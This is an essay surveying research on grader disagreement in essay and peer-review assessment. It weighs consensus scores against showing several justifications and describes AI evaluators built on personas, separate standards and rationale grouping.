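Fazelpour and Fleisher use these reasons to guide decisions before, during and after a task. Beforehand, the organisers should ask whether disagreement could help and whose perspectives they need. During the task, they should let participants respond to one another, or at least collect justifications along with verdicts. Afterwards, they should report what people disagreed about and why. For grading, the justifications matter most because they let a reader discount a judgement that rests on a fallacy or a missing fact.

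This framework concerns the development of AI systems and leaves open how much of the disagreement in a real set of marks is relevant. Discouragingly, it may be very little. *ICLE++* (2026), a project in which pairs of annotators scored traits of essays, found that 31–40% of scores differed by exactly half a point. Most of these gaps arose because the annotators could award half points and had no rule for borderline essays, not because they held different views of good writing. They then agreed to give such essays the closest possible score.

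*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives a more hopeful estimate, based on two datasets in which people compared or rated chatbot answers. It reports that people disagreed about over 30% of the examples, and that pure error accounted for fewer than 25% of those disagreements. But the other causes include ambiguous tasks as well as differing values, so the remaining disagreements can't all be counted as differing standards.

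Even systematic disagreement can be hard to classify. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated a chatbot's answers about mental health. One expert gave 92% of the answers a 2 for keeping suitable boundaries, while another spread their ratings across 3, 4 and 5. The study attributes this to fundamentally different standards, and the first expert did emphasise cultural context and therapeutic engagement, which are relevant to the work. However, someone who gives nearly every answer the same low mark may just be severe, or may not be distinguishing between the answers.

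The graders' reasons therefore have to establish the premise case by case.

### Can anything settle which standard is right?

Evidence from outside the grading might show that one standard is better than another, a possibility raised in *Beyond Agreement*. Thomas and colleagues argue that researchers in education rely too much on agreement between graders, because graders can agree on a shallow judgement or disagree over two valid readings. The paper describes several additional ways to check the quality of marks and labels.

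Some of these methods do not preserve disagreement. For example, when people chose the better of two answers instead of marking each one separately, alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on a reading test. Other methods test marks against results. In one study, trainee tutors answered open questions and multiple-choice questions about the same skills. Human marks for the open answers correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.421, and the marks of two AI models did so at 0.406 and 0.477. A school could compare standards in a similar way. If marks that emphasise evidence predict students' later writing better than marks that emphasise style, the school has a reason to emphasise evidence.

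Such comparisons need far more data. This study included only 88 people, so the differences between the three correlations could easily be due to chance. Results also cannot settle a dispute about goals. The best predictor of success in writing laboratory reports may be a poor predictor for speeches, so a school must decide which kind of writing it cares about before it can use either result. The claim that nothing settles the matter is strongest where people disagree about the purpose of the work, and it may stop being true as evidence improves.

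The claim's force depends on what the institution has already decided. Sometimes there is no single correct way to weight an essay's qualities. One persuasive essay may have excellent evidence and another may be more moving, and there may be no fact about how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Persistent disagreement does not prove this, since experts also disagree about questions that have answers. But if competent people can defend two different weightings, and neither serves the assignment's purpose better, an evaluator has good reason to show both.

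An AI grader is hard to test in such cases because there is no single mark for it to match. *GrowLoop* (2026), a method for evaluating conversations, measures how often AI scores match the experts' labels when the experts are unanimous. Where experts legitimately differ, it checks only whether the AI's judgement is reasonable. In one example, three annotators gave scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the AI's score fell within their range. Those were the only scores available, so this was almost certain to happen, and only the AI's justification could show whether its judgement was reasonable.

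In other cases, the institution could choose a standard but has not. The annotators for *ICLE++* judged whether essays kept to their prompts, some of which had several parts. Some annotators gave a high score if the whole essay addressed one part, while others required it to address all the parts and nothing else. Whoever sets the task can settle this by saying what they want. Until then, students should know that both readings exist. Afterwards, the school has much less reason to show both, although some graders may still disagree with the new rule.

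The argument for keeping disagreement is weakest when the institution has chosen a standard and a grader departs from it. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes AI-graded exams with a stated policy that the weakest portion should determine the overall grade, so a student who gets 5, 5 and 2 should receive a 2. A grader who averages the portions would award a 4. When the researchers had other AI models regrade the exams, the new grades matched the originals only about a third of the time. Some of the disagreement came from this kind of averaging. Applying one rule consistently removed half of the disagreement, and the rest came from how strictly each grader credited knowledge that students showed without prompting.

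A justification based on averaging doesn't help a student in that course, even if averaging is sensible. Nor does a justification from a grader who ignores an explicit requirement. *Judging the Judges* describes a rubric that required answers to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. That answer plainly fails the rubric, even though someone might defend it in an ethics seminar.

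A grader who rejects the policy may still have a good point. Whoever wrote the policy should hear it, because they can change the policy for the next group of students.

### What one number hides

Suppose that grader A's overall mark gives a weight of 70% to evidence and 30% to style, and grader B does the reverse. Two essays have these qualities:

| | Evidence | Style | A's mark | B's mark | Average |
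|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Essay 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both essays have the same average, which hides how heavily essay 1's mark depends on the grader's priorities. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* objects that such averages match no expert's judgement and may reflect "some new, unknown value framework". That is a little too strong for this example, because a grader who weights evidence and style equally would give exactly the average mark. Equal weighting is reasonable, but nobody chose it, and it would change if a different grader joined the panel.

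A serious objection to showing several justifications is that separate marks for evidence and style would show the strengths of essay 1 more simply, and many schools already use analytic rubrics. But a student cannot tell from those marks why grader A prefers essay 1 and grader B prefers essay 2. The student also needs to know how much each grader thinks evidence and style should count.

A total score can also hide disagreement about separate qualities, as it did for the Korean essays. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scoring answers to four economics tasks disagreed on most of the criteria but agreed more on the total, partly because their differences cancelled out.

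A student can use graders' differing justifications to revise an essay, and a teacher can use them to decide how far to trust a mark. An admissions office with thousands of applications may have little use for them. A measure of uncertainty would show the office which marks to treat with caution, and would take less time to read than two justifications.

### The case for consensus

The simplest argument for consensus is fairness. Suppose two students hand in essays of the same quality. One essay goes to a teacher who values evidence and the other to a teacher who values style, and only one student passes. Neither student chose their grader, and explaining the teachers' philosophies doesn't make the result fair to the student who failed.

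Some specialists in writing assessment have resisted this argument. *Theory Under Construction*, a book chapter on the theory of writing assessment, describes a dispute between Edward White, who held that a test must be reliable to be fair, and Brian Huot and Michael Williamson, who replied that White had turned a technical issue into an ethical one. Huot argued that consistency is only part of fairness, which also requires that students know the basis for their marks. He is right that a consistent test can be unfair, for example when every grader penalises the same dialect, but this does not make inconsistency acceptable. In *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (O'Neill, 2011), a review of this debate, the writing specialist Irvin Peckham makes the practical point that placing students in courses may not be fair if readers often disagree about where they belong.

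However, much of the fairness objection is that a student's result depends on which teacher they happen to get. Applying both standards to every student would remove this problem, and although that would be expensive with human graders, it would be cheap with AI. The school would still need a rule, announced in advance, for turning the two marks into a pass or a fail, and any such rule produces a consensus score. Fairness therefore requires a common procedure for making the decision, but it does not require the school to hide the reasons behind the decision.

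Averaging has a further advantage, which is that it cancels error. If each grader's mark contains random error with variance σ², and the errors are independent, the average of k marks has an error variance of:

σ² / k

With a typical error of one point per grader, four graders reduce it to half a point. If the errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance is instead:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

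When the correlation between graders' errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging four graders reduces a one-point error only to about 0.8 points, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.7. Adding AI graders that make the same mistakes therefore helps much less than it seems. Even so, an average is usually a better estimate than the mark of one grader chosen at random. Students who see individual marks lose some of this protection against error, and may rewrite an essay because of one grader's mistake.

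### Validity without reliability

Measurement specialists commonly treat reliability as a condition of validity. In classical test theory, a score's reliability limits its correlation with anything else:

correlation with any other measure ≤ √reliability

The median correlation between readers in the 1961 ETS study was 0.31. If that is a single reader's reliability, the reader's grades cannot correlate above about 0.56 with later success or any other measure. Such grades are mostly error, which makes them a poor basis for any decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems, asks developers to report how well human graders agreed, on the grounds that high agreement supports a test's validity.

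But agreement between graders measures reliability in this sense only if the graders are trying to measure the same thing. If one perfectly consistent grader marks only evidence, another marks only style, and the two qualities are unrelated, their marks will have a correlation of 0, even though each set of marks perfectly measures one quality. Their disagreement shows that a school that uses them interchangeably has not decided what it is measuring.

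The measurement theorist Pamela Moss challenged the traditional view in "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" (1994). O'Neill's review explains her argument in full. Moss was concerned with work such as portfolios, in which students may complete very different tasks. Independent graders often disagree about such work. Schools usually raise agreement by standardising it, but they may then stop assessing abilities that do not fit a standard format.

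Moss proposed an alternative from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Readers who know the student's circumstances would consider all of the work together, interpret each part in light of the whole, and debate their interpretations using evidence, and they could change their minds as they argued. According to *Theory Under Construction*, Moss noted that educators already make hiring and tenure decisions this way. She wanted to keep reliability but stop treating consistency between independent observers as the only acceptable evidence.

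Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what reliability means. A valid assessment can do without reliability if the word means only particular statistics, such as the correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw. Someone who uncritically trusts misleading or fraudulent evidence might reach a true conclusion by luck, but the conclusion would still not be valid.

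Mislevy's distinction is compatible with Moss's proposal, but it requires readers who reject agreement statistics to offer some other reason to trust their judgements, such as a debate that outsiders can examine. An AI evaluator that shows several justifications must do the same. It cannot treat low agreement between graders as evidence of rich interpretation.

Moss also only partly supports showing several justifications. She values disagreement during the debate, but the debate ends in a single decision that the readers reach by consensus or compromise. Her proposal supports giving reasons and listening to dissent more clearly than it supports leaving students with two verdicts.

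### Feedback and decisions

How much these objections matter depends on what the assessment is for. When a student is revising a draft, nobody has to decide which of two defensible standards is correct. One reader may want more evidence and another a livelier opening, and the student can choose between them or try to satisfy both. An unhelpful comment wastes some time, but the student can discuss it with a teacher.

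When a mark decides admission or a degree, the institution must say yes or no, the student often cannot try again soon, and other candidates are competing for the same place. The institution should therefore state its standard in advance, apply it to everyone and produce one result. It can still record the reasons of graders who disagreed, which would help with appeals and improving the rubric.

Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky concluded that scores were adequate for deciding which teachers to certify but gave a poor picture of their teaching. *Theory Under Construction* describes their work on a certification system for English teachers in the United States, in which judges wrote interpretive summaries of each candidate's teaching. Because the system also needed scores, they built rubrics to convert the summaries into numbers. They found the conversion "contrived, somewhat arbitrary,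 and overly reductionist".

Washington State University used discussion more selectively when placing students in writing courses. As O'Neill describes it, one reader decided whether a student should take the regular course, and a panel of experts considered the students who did not clearly belong there. The panel could confer, but each student still received one placement.

Many course marks both guide the student's next essay and count towards a degree. These marks should follow the announced standard, but the comments can include other views if they clearly identify the view that determined the mark.

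### A factual error and an unusual essay

Suppose a science test asks why a hammer and a feather dropped on the Moon land at the same time. A student writes that the Moon has no air to slow the feather and no gravity to pull one object harder than the other. The part about air is correct, but the Moon does have gravity, and without it neither object would fall. Grader A gives the answer 4 out of 5, and grader B gives it 1.

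If A thinks that the Moon has no gravity, A has made a factual mistake. The evaluator should correct A's justification, because presenting it as another perspective would teach the student something false. The disagreement is still useful as a warning. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters beyond subjective tasks, because one person may notice something that everyone else has missed. If B were the only one of five graders to spot the error, a majority vote would hide it. The evaluator should therefore check the fact and then report the answer.

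A might instead recognise the error but believe that the correct point about air deserves most of the marks. This is a disagreement about partial credit, and many examinations have rules for it. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found both kinds of problem when AI graded physics olympiad papers. The AI sometimes gave partial credit for plausible-looking work that human examiners thought was worth nothing. It could also recognise an early error but apply the rules for later steps differently from the examiners. If the examination has a rule, the evaluator should follow it. If a classroom teacher has set no rule, A and B may both be reasonable about how many marks to deduct, and the teacher should choose.

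Suppose an assignment asks for an argumentative essay about whether a family should sell its farm. Most students state a position, support it and answer an objection. One student writes a series of letters between two sisters who disagree. By the last letter, the case for selling is strong, but neither sister has stated it as a thesis. Grader A gives the essay 5 out of 5 because it treats both sides seriously and is persuasive. Grader B gives it 2 because the reader has to piece the argument together.

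The graders could easily still disagree after discussing the essay. A can admit that there is no thesis, and B can admit that the letters are moving, without either changing their mark. Both reasons concern argument, and both graders can point to evidence in the text. A reader would probably take an average of 3.5 to mean a fairly good conventional essay, but neither grader would describe it that way.

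The purpose of the assignment determines what should happen next. In a course on persuasive writing with no required form, the student should see both justifications, since each describes a real effect of the essay on a competent reader. If the rubric asks for "a clear position" without saying whether the student must state it outright, the teacher needs to decide what the phrase means and should not penalise this student for failing to guess. If an examination explicitly requires a thesis in the opening paragraph, the student should lose the marks the rubric assigns to it, even if A's praise is deserved. A's objection then gives the examiners a reason to reconsider the requirement before the next examination.

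Originality does not excuse other weaknesses. If the letters contain no real argument, A may be rewarding the surprise of an unusual form. The evaluator should be able to point to the passages where each sister gives reasons and answers the other. If it cannot, A's justification fails for the same reason as one that relies on a false statement about the Moon.

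## How an AI evaluator can show several justifications for a score

In a paper about school science lessons, Peng He, Zhaohui Li and colleagues (2026) argued for showing teachers several justifications. (This paper and the study with the bone-marrow rubric are separate works, both titled *Judging the Judges*.) They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 12 well-regarded teaching units from 0 to 3 on each of nine rubric items and give a rationale for each score. Two experts in science education then recorded whether they agreed with each score and each rationale.

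The experts agreed with 86.1% of the rationales but only 69.6% of the scores, so a reader can evidently accept a model's reasons and still reject its score. The gap was widest for Claude, where they accepted 81.6% of the rationales but 37.0% of the scores. Severity probably explains much of this gap, because Claude's scores averaged 2.18, compared with 2.81 for GPT-4o and 2.96 for Gemini.

The experts also disagreed with each other. In one lesson, eight- and nine-year-olds build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts them to use scientific ideas such as force, so the lesson could turn into arts and crafts. Peng He and colleagues conclude that an AI evaluator could show teachers both kinds of justification and let them switch between the two. They are building such a system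 but have not yet reported a test of it.

Anyone who builds an AI evaluator that shows several justifications for a score has to choose the grading standards, apply each one independently, and require evidence from the work. They then have to group the rationales, display them, and decide how to set a final mark if the work needs one.

### Choosing the standards

The easiest approach is to use several existing models and treat each as a standard. *AERA Chat* (Li, Bobrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that does this. A teacher uploads a question, a marking scheme and a batch of student answers, and the platform shows each model's mark and rationale on parallel cards. This takes no design work, but it also means nobody has chosen the standards. A teacher who sees that GPT-4o gave a 2 and another model gave a 3 does not know what view of good work either mark represents.

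A language model can also invent the standards it grades by. *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (Jang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) presents Roundtable Essay Scoring, in which the model first generates personas to suit the task and the student, such as a middle-school teacher for an eighth-grader's essay. Each persona writes its own rubric, then gives a rationale and a score for each trait in it. With four personas and three traits each, the essay gets 12 trait scores. The model then simulates a discussion between the personas. A moderator, also a language model, settles their differences and gives one overall score.

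The researchers tested this on ASAP's eight writing tasks. The table gives the average agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes a rationale, then a score | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| One model scores each trait of a human-written rubric | 0.412 | 0.304 |
| Roundtable Essay Scoring | 0.483 | 0.499 |

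Most of the gain remained without the discussion. With GPT-4.1 mini, the full method improved on the simplest one by 32.7%, compared with 20.6% for a version without the discussion. The number of traits mattered more. Raising it from 4 to 12 increased agreement by 22.9%, although going from 12 to 20 added only 2.5%.

These results show that the method predicts human consensus scores better than a single prompt does, but the personas may not represent real differences among teachers. The 12 criteria may simply cover more of what the human graders considered.

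A designer who wants real differences can model particular people. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 AI-generated product ideas on six qualities, including technical validity and market size. They gave language models up to nine scored examples and had them predict how a given expert would score a new idea. The examples for a personalized judge came from that expert, while those for an aggregate judge came from other experts.

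The personalized judges' scores were usually closer to the expert's. Some of that advantage could come just from knowing how strict the expert was, so a second comparison is more informative. For each quality, the researchers measured the overlap between the ideas the expert scored above the expert's own median and the ideas the judge scored above its own median. Strictness has little effect on this measure. For technical validity, the overlap was 0.714 with a personalized judge and 0.594 with an aggregate one. The personalized judge did better on five of the six qualities, all except innovativeness.

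The imitation was still poor in absolute terms. When GPT-5 mini was the personalized judge, Krippendorff's alpha between its scores and the expert's was 0.404 for user need, 0.257 for market size and −0.119 for competitive advantage. A display that attributed the judge's rationales to the expert would often misrepresent the expert. Personalized judges also need each person's past marks, which can go out of date, as the drift in experts' scores in the study by Lin and colleagues suggests.

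A designer can instead write the standards down as weights. *CoGrader* (2025) describes a tool for marking project reports in which the AI suggests measures of quality and formulas for calculating them. The instructor selects the measures, sees the AI's score and comments for each, and can change any score. CoGrader represents one instructor's standard at a time, but a department could apply two instructors' formulas to the same set of scores. Weights are easy to apply and explain, but they cannot express every standard, such as a view that only excellent ideas excuse bad spelling.

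### Who chooses, and the risk of invented diversity

Whoever picks the standards decides which disagreements a teacher can see. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. In most teams, one person or group had the final say over the criteria. One participant recalled colleagues keeping only the requirements that "they think the LLM could correctly do". In essay marking, this would favour standards about structure and grammar over standards about humour or voice.

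The researchers then built MultEval, a tool that helps several people write criteria for an LLM judge. A user can reword a criterion privately, see which verdicts change, and send the new wording to the team with an example. Colleagues vote and comment, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal.

The tool also tries to identify what kind of disagreement lies behind each proposal:

- **Meaning:** people read the wording of a criterion differently.
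- **Mental model:** they expect the criterion to work differently in practice.
- **Information:** one person knows something the others do not.
- **Goals:** they want different outcomes.
- **Taste:** they have different priorities among values.

Sorting disagreements this way would help in choosing standards, because a dispute about meaning calls for a clearer rubric, while a dispute about taste may justify keeping two standards. But people cannot yet do this sorting reliably. When two of the researchers independently labelled 40 proposals written by GPT-5, their alpha was 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals, and close to zero for mental model and information. It was lowest, at −0.09, for taste, the category closest to a difference in held standards. After the two researchers agreed on the labels through discussion, a language model matched those labels with an alpha between 0.225 and 0.605.

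Four university teaching experts tried MultEval together for half an hour and disagreed very little, perhaps because they shared a professional background. They were reluctant to appoint an administrator, and the person who took the role saw it as "just a logistical administrative role", although the software gave him the power to reject proposals. MultEval reveals disagreements, but its process ends with a single set of criteria. A school could use the same process to approve two standards when discussion shows that its teachers have different priorities.

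Personas carry a different risk, that the diversity they show may be invented. A model told to play a strict grammarian will probably find grammatical faults in any essay, whether or not a real teacher would mention them. Personas can also miss real differences between graders because they all run on one model and share its blind spots. None of the language models in the Thai bar examination study consistently marked the way examiner A did, and four personas based on one of them would be unlikely to do better.

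MultEval also offers personas based on the roles in a team, but Chiang and colleagues intend them to remind users to consult the real people, which is a sensible limit. Before a school shows a persona's standard to students, at least one competent teacher should have read it and be willing to mark by it. The display should also state where each standard came from, because a standard written by the English department and one generated by a language model for a single essay deserve different amounts of trust.

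### Applying each standard independently

The evaluator should apply each standard in a separate run, with no access to the scores and rationales from the other runs. If one model writes all the assessments in a single response, the earlier ones may influence the later ones. Roundtable Essay Scoring keeps its personas apart while they score, but then generates their whole discussion in one response.

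Discussion can be useful if it does not change the scores. *When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two AI agents rate how strongly two peer reviews contradict each other. If their ratings differ, the agents argue for several rounds but may not change their ratings. Keeping the ratings fixed stops the agents from drifting into agreement and makes them give fuller reasons. Another agent then picks one of the two ratings. An evaluator for teachers could use the same rule and leave out the final pick.

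Independent assessments are harder to compare. Using the same headings for every standard would help a teacher compare them, but it also makes the scores more alike. Song and colleagues estimate that sharing only the structure of a rubric accounted for 62% of the agreement between their judges. One compromise is to score the work by each standard's own criteria and sort the rationales under common headings afterwards.

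Producing several justifications also costs more. Grading against four standards, with three runs per standard to average out random variation, takes 12 runs per essay, or 360 for a class of 30. Debates between models add to the cost. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that multi-agent judging took more than ten rounds of interaction per item, which made it too expensive to run on a full benchmark with leading models. Using smaller models can save money. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting AI evaluations, earlier research found that a varied panel of small models could outperform a single leading model for as little as one-seventh of the cost.

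Before anyone compares the scores, the evaluator should also report how strict each source usually is. Otherwise a teacher may take Claude's lower marks for a considered view of science teaching. Borchers, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Learning from Judgment*, tried to separate what a student wrote from the habits of the teacher who marked it. They used 30,585 written answers from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, where 99 teachers had marked them without a common rubric. Their statistical models predicted whether an answer had received a high mark:

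| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The student's text | 0.626 |
| The average of the teacher's earlier marks | 0.799 |
| Both | 0.815 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-marked answer above a randomly chosen low-marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. By this measure, the teacher's past average predicted the mark much better than the text did. This does not prove that marks depend more on the teacher than on the work, because a teacher with able students will also have a high average, and the text model was simple and could not process diagrams or the steps of a calculation.

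Borchers and colleagues suggest a dashboard that would show teachers how much a predicted mark depends on their own marking history and how much on the answer. It would flag cases where the two conflict. In their test data, both models with access to the text rated 60 answers as correct that the teacher-only model did not. The dashboard is only a proposal, and it would show teachers how strictly they mark but not what standards they apply.

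### Requiring evidence from the work

Each rationale should quote the passages it relies on, so that a teacher can check it without rereading the whole essay. Software can easily catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the essay. A reader still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, which is harder.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes RULERS, a method that turns a six-level essay rubric into four traits, 20 checklist items and rules about what counts as evidence for each. This set is locked before scoring begins, so the judge cannot reinterpret the rubric from one essay to the next. An evaluator with several standards would need a locked set for each one. Locked sets are also rigid, so the essay written as letters between two sisters might fail an item that asks for a thesis statement, even under a standard meant to reward essays like it.

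Missing material needs a different rule because a rationale cannot quote an absent counter-argument. It can instead quote the claim that needed an answer and name the paragraphs where a reader would expect one.

AERA Chat shows why highlighting alone is not enough. It uses colour to mark key points in the student's answer and the reasons for and against each mark in the rationale. But GPT-4o adds the colours separately, so they do not show what led another model to its score. When annotators checked each model's rationales for 20 answers, they judged only 40% to 45% of them to be free of mistakes. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. Still, even a model that marks accurately can give faulty reasons. One of those tested, which Li and colleagues had trained for this kind of marking, matched human marks well (QWK between 0.73 and 0.82), but annotators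 accepted only 40% of its rationales.

### Grouping the rationales

A teacher with 30 essays will not read 12 rationales for each, so the evaluator has to group similar ones. It is better to group them by reason and then look at how the reasons relate to the scores. Grouping by score is easy but can put opposite reasons together, such as a 3 for a dull argument in perfect prose and a 3 for a brilliant argument in chaotic prose.

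Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, do this for online content moderation, where the decision is whether to keep or remove a post. Their scheme has four outcomes, each with a default response:

| | Same decision | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar reasoning** | Accept the decision | Send the case to a person |
| **Different reasoning** | Accept the decision and keep the different explanations | Look for more context |

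If several AI agents describe a case similarly but decide differently, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, and more information is unlikely to settle the disagreement. If their descriptions also differ, the case itself may be unclear.

To test the scheme, the researchers gave one model five prompts, each telling it to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The five versions judged 600 posts that people had already labelled for hate speech. The human labellers disagreed more about posts on which the AI versions reached different decisions. However, their average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.782 when the AI reasoning was similar and 0.751 when it was different. The study therefore gives little support for the most useful part of the scheme, the distinction between a conflict of values and an unclear case.

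The similarity measure may be part of the problem. It converts each rationale into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists, which Wawer and Chudziak call a coarse substitute for comparing the reasoning. Two sentences such as "the essay answers the main objection" and "the essay fails to answer the main objection" can be rated very similar because they share a topic. For marked work, an evaluator could instead group rationales by the criterion, the quoted passage, and whether the point raised or lowered the score. It should still show a reason that appears only once, since a teacher may have overlooked it.

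### What the teacher would see

Suppose that two standards, A and B, both give a persuasive essay 5 for ideas and 3 for form. A gives ideas a weight of 0.7 and form 0.3, and B does the reverse:

A: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4

B: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6

This is a case of shared perception and different priorities, which Cao and colleagues found to be common among LLM judges. The display should begin with the agreement, because the teacher needs to read the evidence for the two trait scores only once:

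| | Standard A | Standard B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 5: answers the strongest objection (paragraph 4) | Same |
| Form | 3: paragraphs 2 and 3 are in the wrong order | Same |
| Weight of ideas and form | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Reason for the weights | A sound argument persuades even if the reader has to work to follow it | Readers give up on an argument they cannot follow |
| Mark | 4.4 | 3.6 |

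The teacher then only has to decide how much ideas should count in this assignment. If w is the weight of ideas, the mark is 5w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 2w. Every tenth of weight moved from form to ideas adds 0.2 to the mark. If the pass mark is 4, the essay passes whenever ideas count for at least half, so the teacher does not need an exact weight. A display that rounded to whole marks would hide these differences, since 4.4 and 3.6 both round to 4.

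Now suppose that A and B use the same weights, 0.7 for ideas and 0.3 for form, but B gives the ideas only 4. The marks are 4.4 and 3.7, almost the same pair as before, but the teacher needs to see something quite different:

| | Standard A | Standard B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 5: paragraph 4 answers the objection about cost | 4: that answer depends on a figure with no source |
| Form | 3 | 3 |
| Weight of ideas and form | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
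| Mark | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Here the display should open with paragraph 4 and put the two readings beside it. Asking the teacher about weights would be a distraction. One of the readings may be wrong, so the evaluator should first check whether the student gives a source. If the source is there, B's score needs correcting. If it is missing, and both assessments took account of that, they differ only on how much an unsourced figure matters in a persuasive essay.

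The graders may also differ in both ways at once. If B gives the ideas 4 and weights them at 0.3, B's mark is 3.3, which is 1.1 below A's. The share of the gap that each cause explains depends on which difference is removed first. Changing B's ideas score to match A's raises B's mark by 0.3, and then matching the weights raises it by 0.8. In the opposite order, the weights account for 0.4 and the ideas score for 0.7. The display can avoid false precision by showing B's mark after each change alone, which is 3.6 with A's ideas score and 3.7 with A's weights.

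Existing tools do parts of this. Learning Commons provides evaluators that check AI-written feedback to students for five qualities, such as whether it names a usable next step, and report them as a profile instead of one verdict. Its documentation warns against using the results for grading. The profile has no weights, so it resembles the first two rows of the table for standard A. AERA Chat displays whole rationales side by side but prompts the user to mark one as preferred, and researchers can use those choices to train later models. Such training is reasonable when the other rationales contain mistakes, but when two rationales express different defensible standards, it would gradually train models to stop using one of them.

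### Panels of peer reviewers

In peer review, several reviewers have already written differing justifications. At large AI conferences, an area chair weighs each paper's reviews and recommends a decision. An AI tool can help by organising what the reviewers said.

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) distinguishes assessments from calibrations in review comments. In an assessment, the reviewer checks whether a paper supports its claims and meets scholarly standards, and might point out a missing comparison. In a calibration, the reviewer judges what the contribution is worth, and might call the improvement marginal. The two need different replies because another experiment can answer a doubt about evidence but may not persuade a reader who finds the question unimportant.

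Three language models classified 17,654 comments on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.75 to 0.77. On a separate set of 470 comments, kappa between the models' joint label and the majority label of five people was 0.633, while kappa between pairs of those people averaged 0.555. The models were much less consistent about whether a reviewer had given evidence for a value judgement, with an average kappa of 0.328.

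The researchers sketch a panel view for area chairs, using a real paper whose four reviewers were far apart:

| Reviewer's score | Assessments | Calibrations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |

The average score is 5, which no reviewer gave. The table also shows that the reviewer who gave a 4 made 12 checks of the paper's claims and methods but never said outright what the contribution was worth, so an area chair could ask. This omission is common, as the models found no calibration in 17.0% of the reviews in the study.

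Below the table, the sketch places reviewers' concerns next to the authors' replies. The most negative reviewer doubted that "weak empirical gains" justified the method's added complexity. The authors replied that the method reduced error by over 30% for about 30% more computation. The models disagreed about whether the reviewer had given evidence for the criticism, and the view labels the point "unresolved", which is good practice for any display of this kind. However, a person matched the replies to the concerns, and Na and Kim have not tested whether the view changes area chairs' decisions.

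Kumar and colleagues instead look for direct contradictions between reviews. Their dataset, RevCI, contains 800 pairs of reviews, 352 of which include at least one contradiction. For each contradiction, experts recorded the conflicting passages, the aspect of the paper at issue, an explanation, and an intensity from 1 to 3. For instance, one reviewer might write that a paper has no new findings and another that it is "somewhat novel". An area chair who saw those passages together would know where to look in two long reviews.

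IMPACT, the system with the locked scores, missed contradictions in 19.0% of the pairs that had them and reported some in 16.1% of the pairs that had none. TIDE, a small model trained on IMPACT's output, is much cheaper to run, but it missed contradictions in 37.7% of the pairs that had them and raised false alarms in 30.5% of those that had none. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where contradictions are rarer. If one pair in ten contained a contradiction and IMPACT's error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of its alerts would be correct. Its error rates might be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers selected test pairs that looked likely to contain a contradiction, and ordinary pairs may be easier to dismiss.

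A search for contradictions also misses disagreements about how much each criterion matters. Suppose two reviewers both call a paper original and find its experiments thin, but one recommends acceptance and the other rejection. Their reviews might not contain any sentences that contradict each other. The essay with 5 for ideas and 3 for form raises the same problem. ReviewMap would do better here if the reviewers had explained why originality or evidence mattered more to them.

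### Keeping the rule for the final mark separate

Most systems that generate several assessments do so to reach a better single score. In *MADRAG* (2026), an essay scorer based on debate, a judge consults example essays from across the score range and then decides each trait score. In Roundtable Essay Scoring, the moderator's rationale replaces those of the personas, so a persona's justification can be lost. In the paper's illustration, one persona gives an essay 5 for its clarity and strength of opinion, but the final rationale for the overall score of 3 is that the essay "lacks clarity and persuasiveness".

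The alternative is to store the individual assessments before applying a rule to them, so that the school can later change the rule without marking the essays again. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends, for AI systems in general, recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently before deciding what the system should do about the disagreement.

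The final score depends on which rule the school uses. In the first version of the example, a school that has announced A's weights should award 4.4 and can include B's justification as a comment. A school that averages the two standards awards 4.0, in effect counting ideas and form equally. A school that leaves the decision to the teacher benefits from the teacher's knowledge of the assignment, but grading takes longer and is somewhat less consistent between classes.

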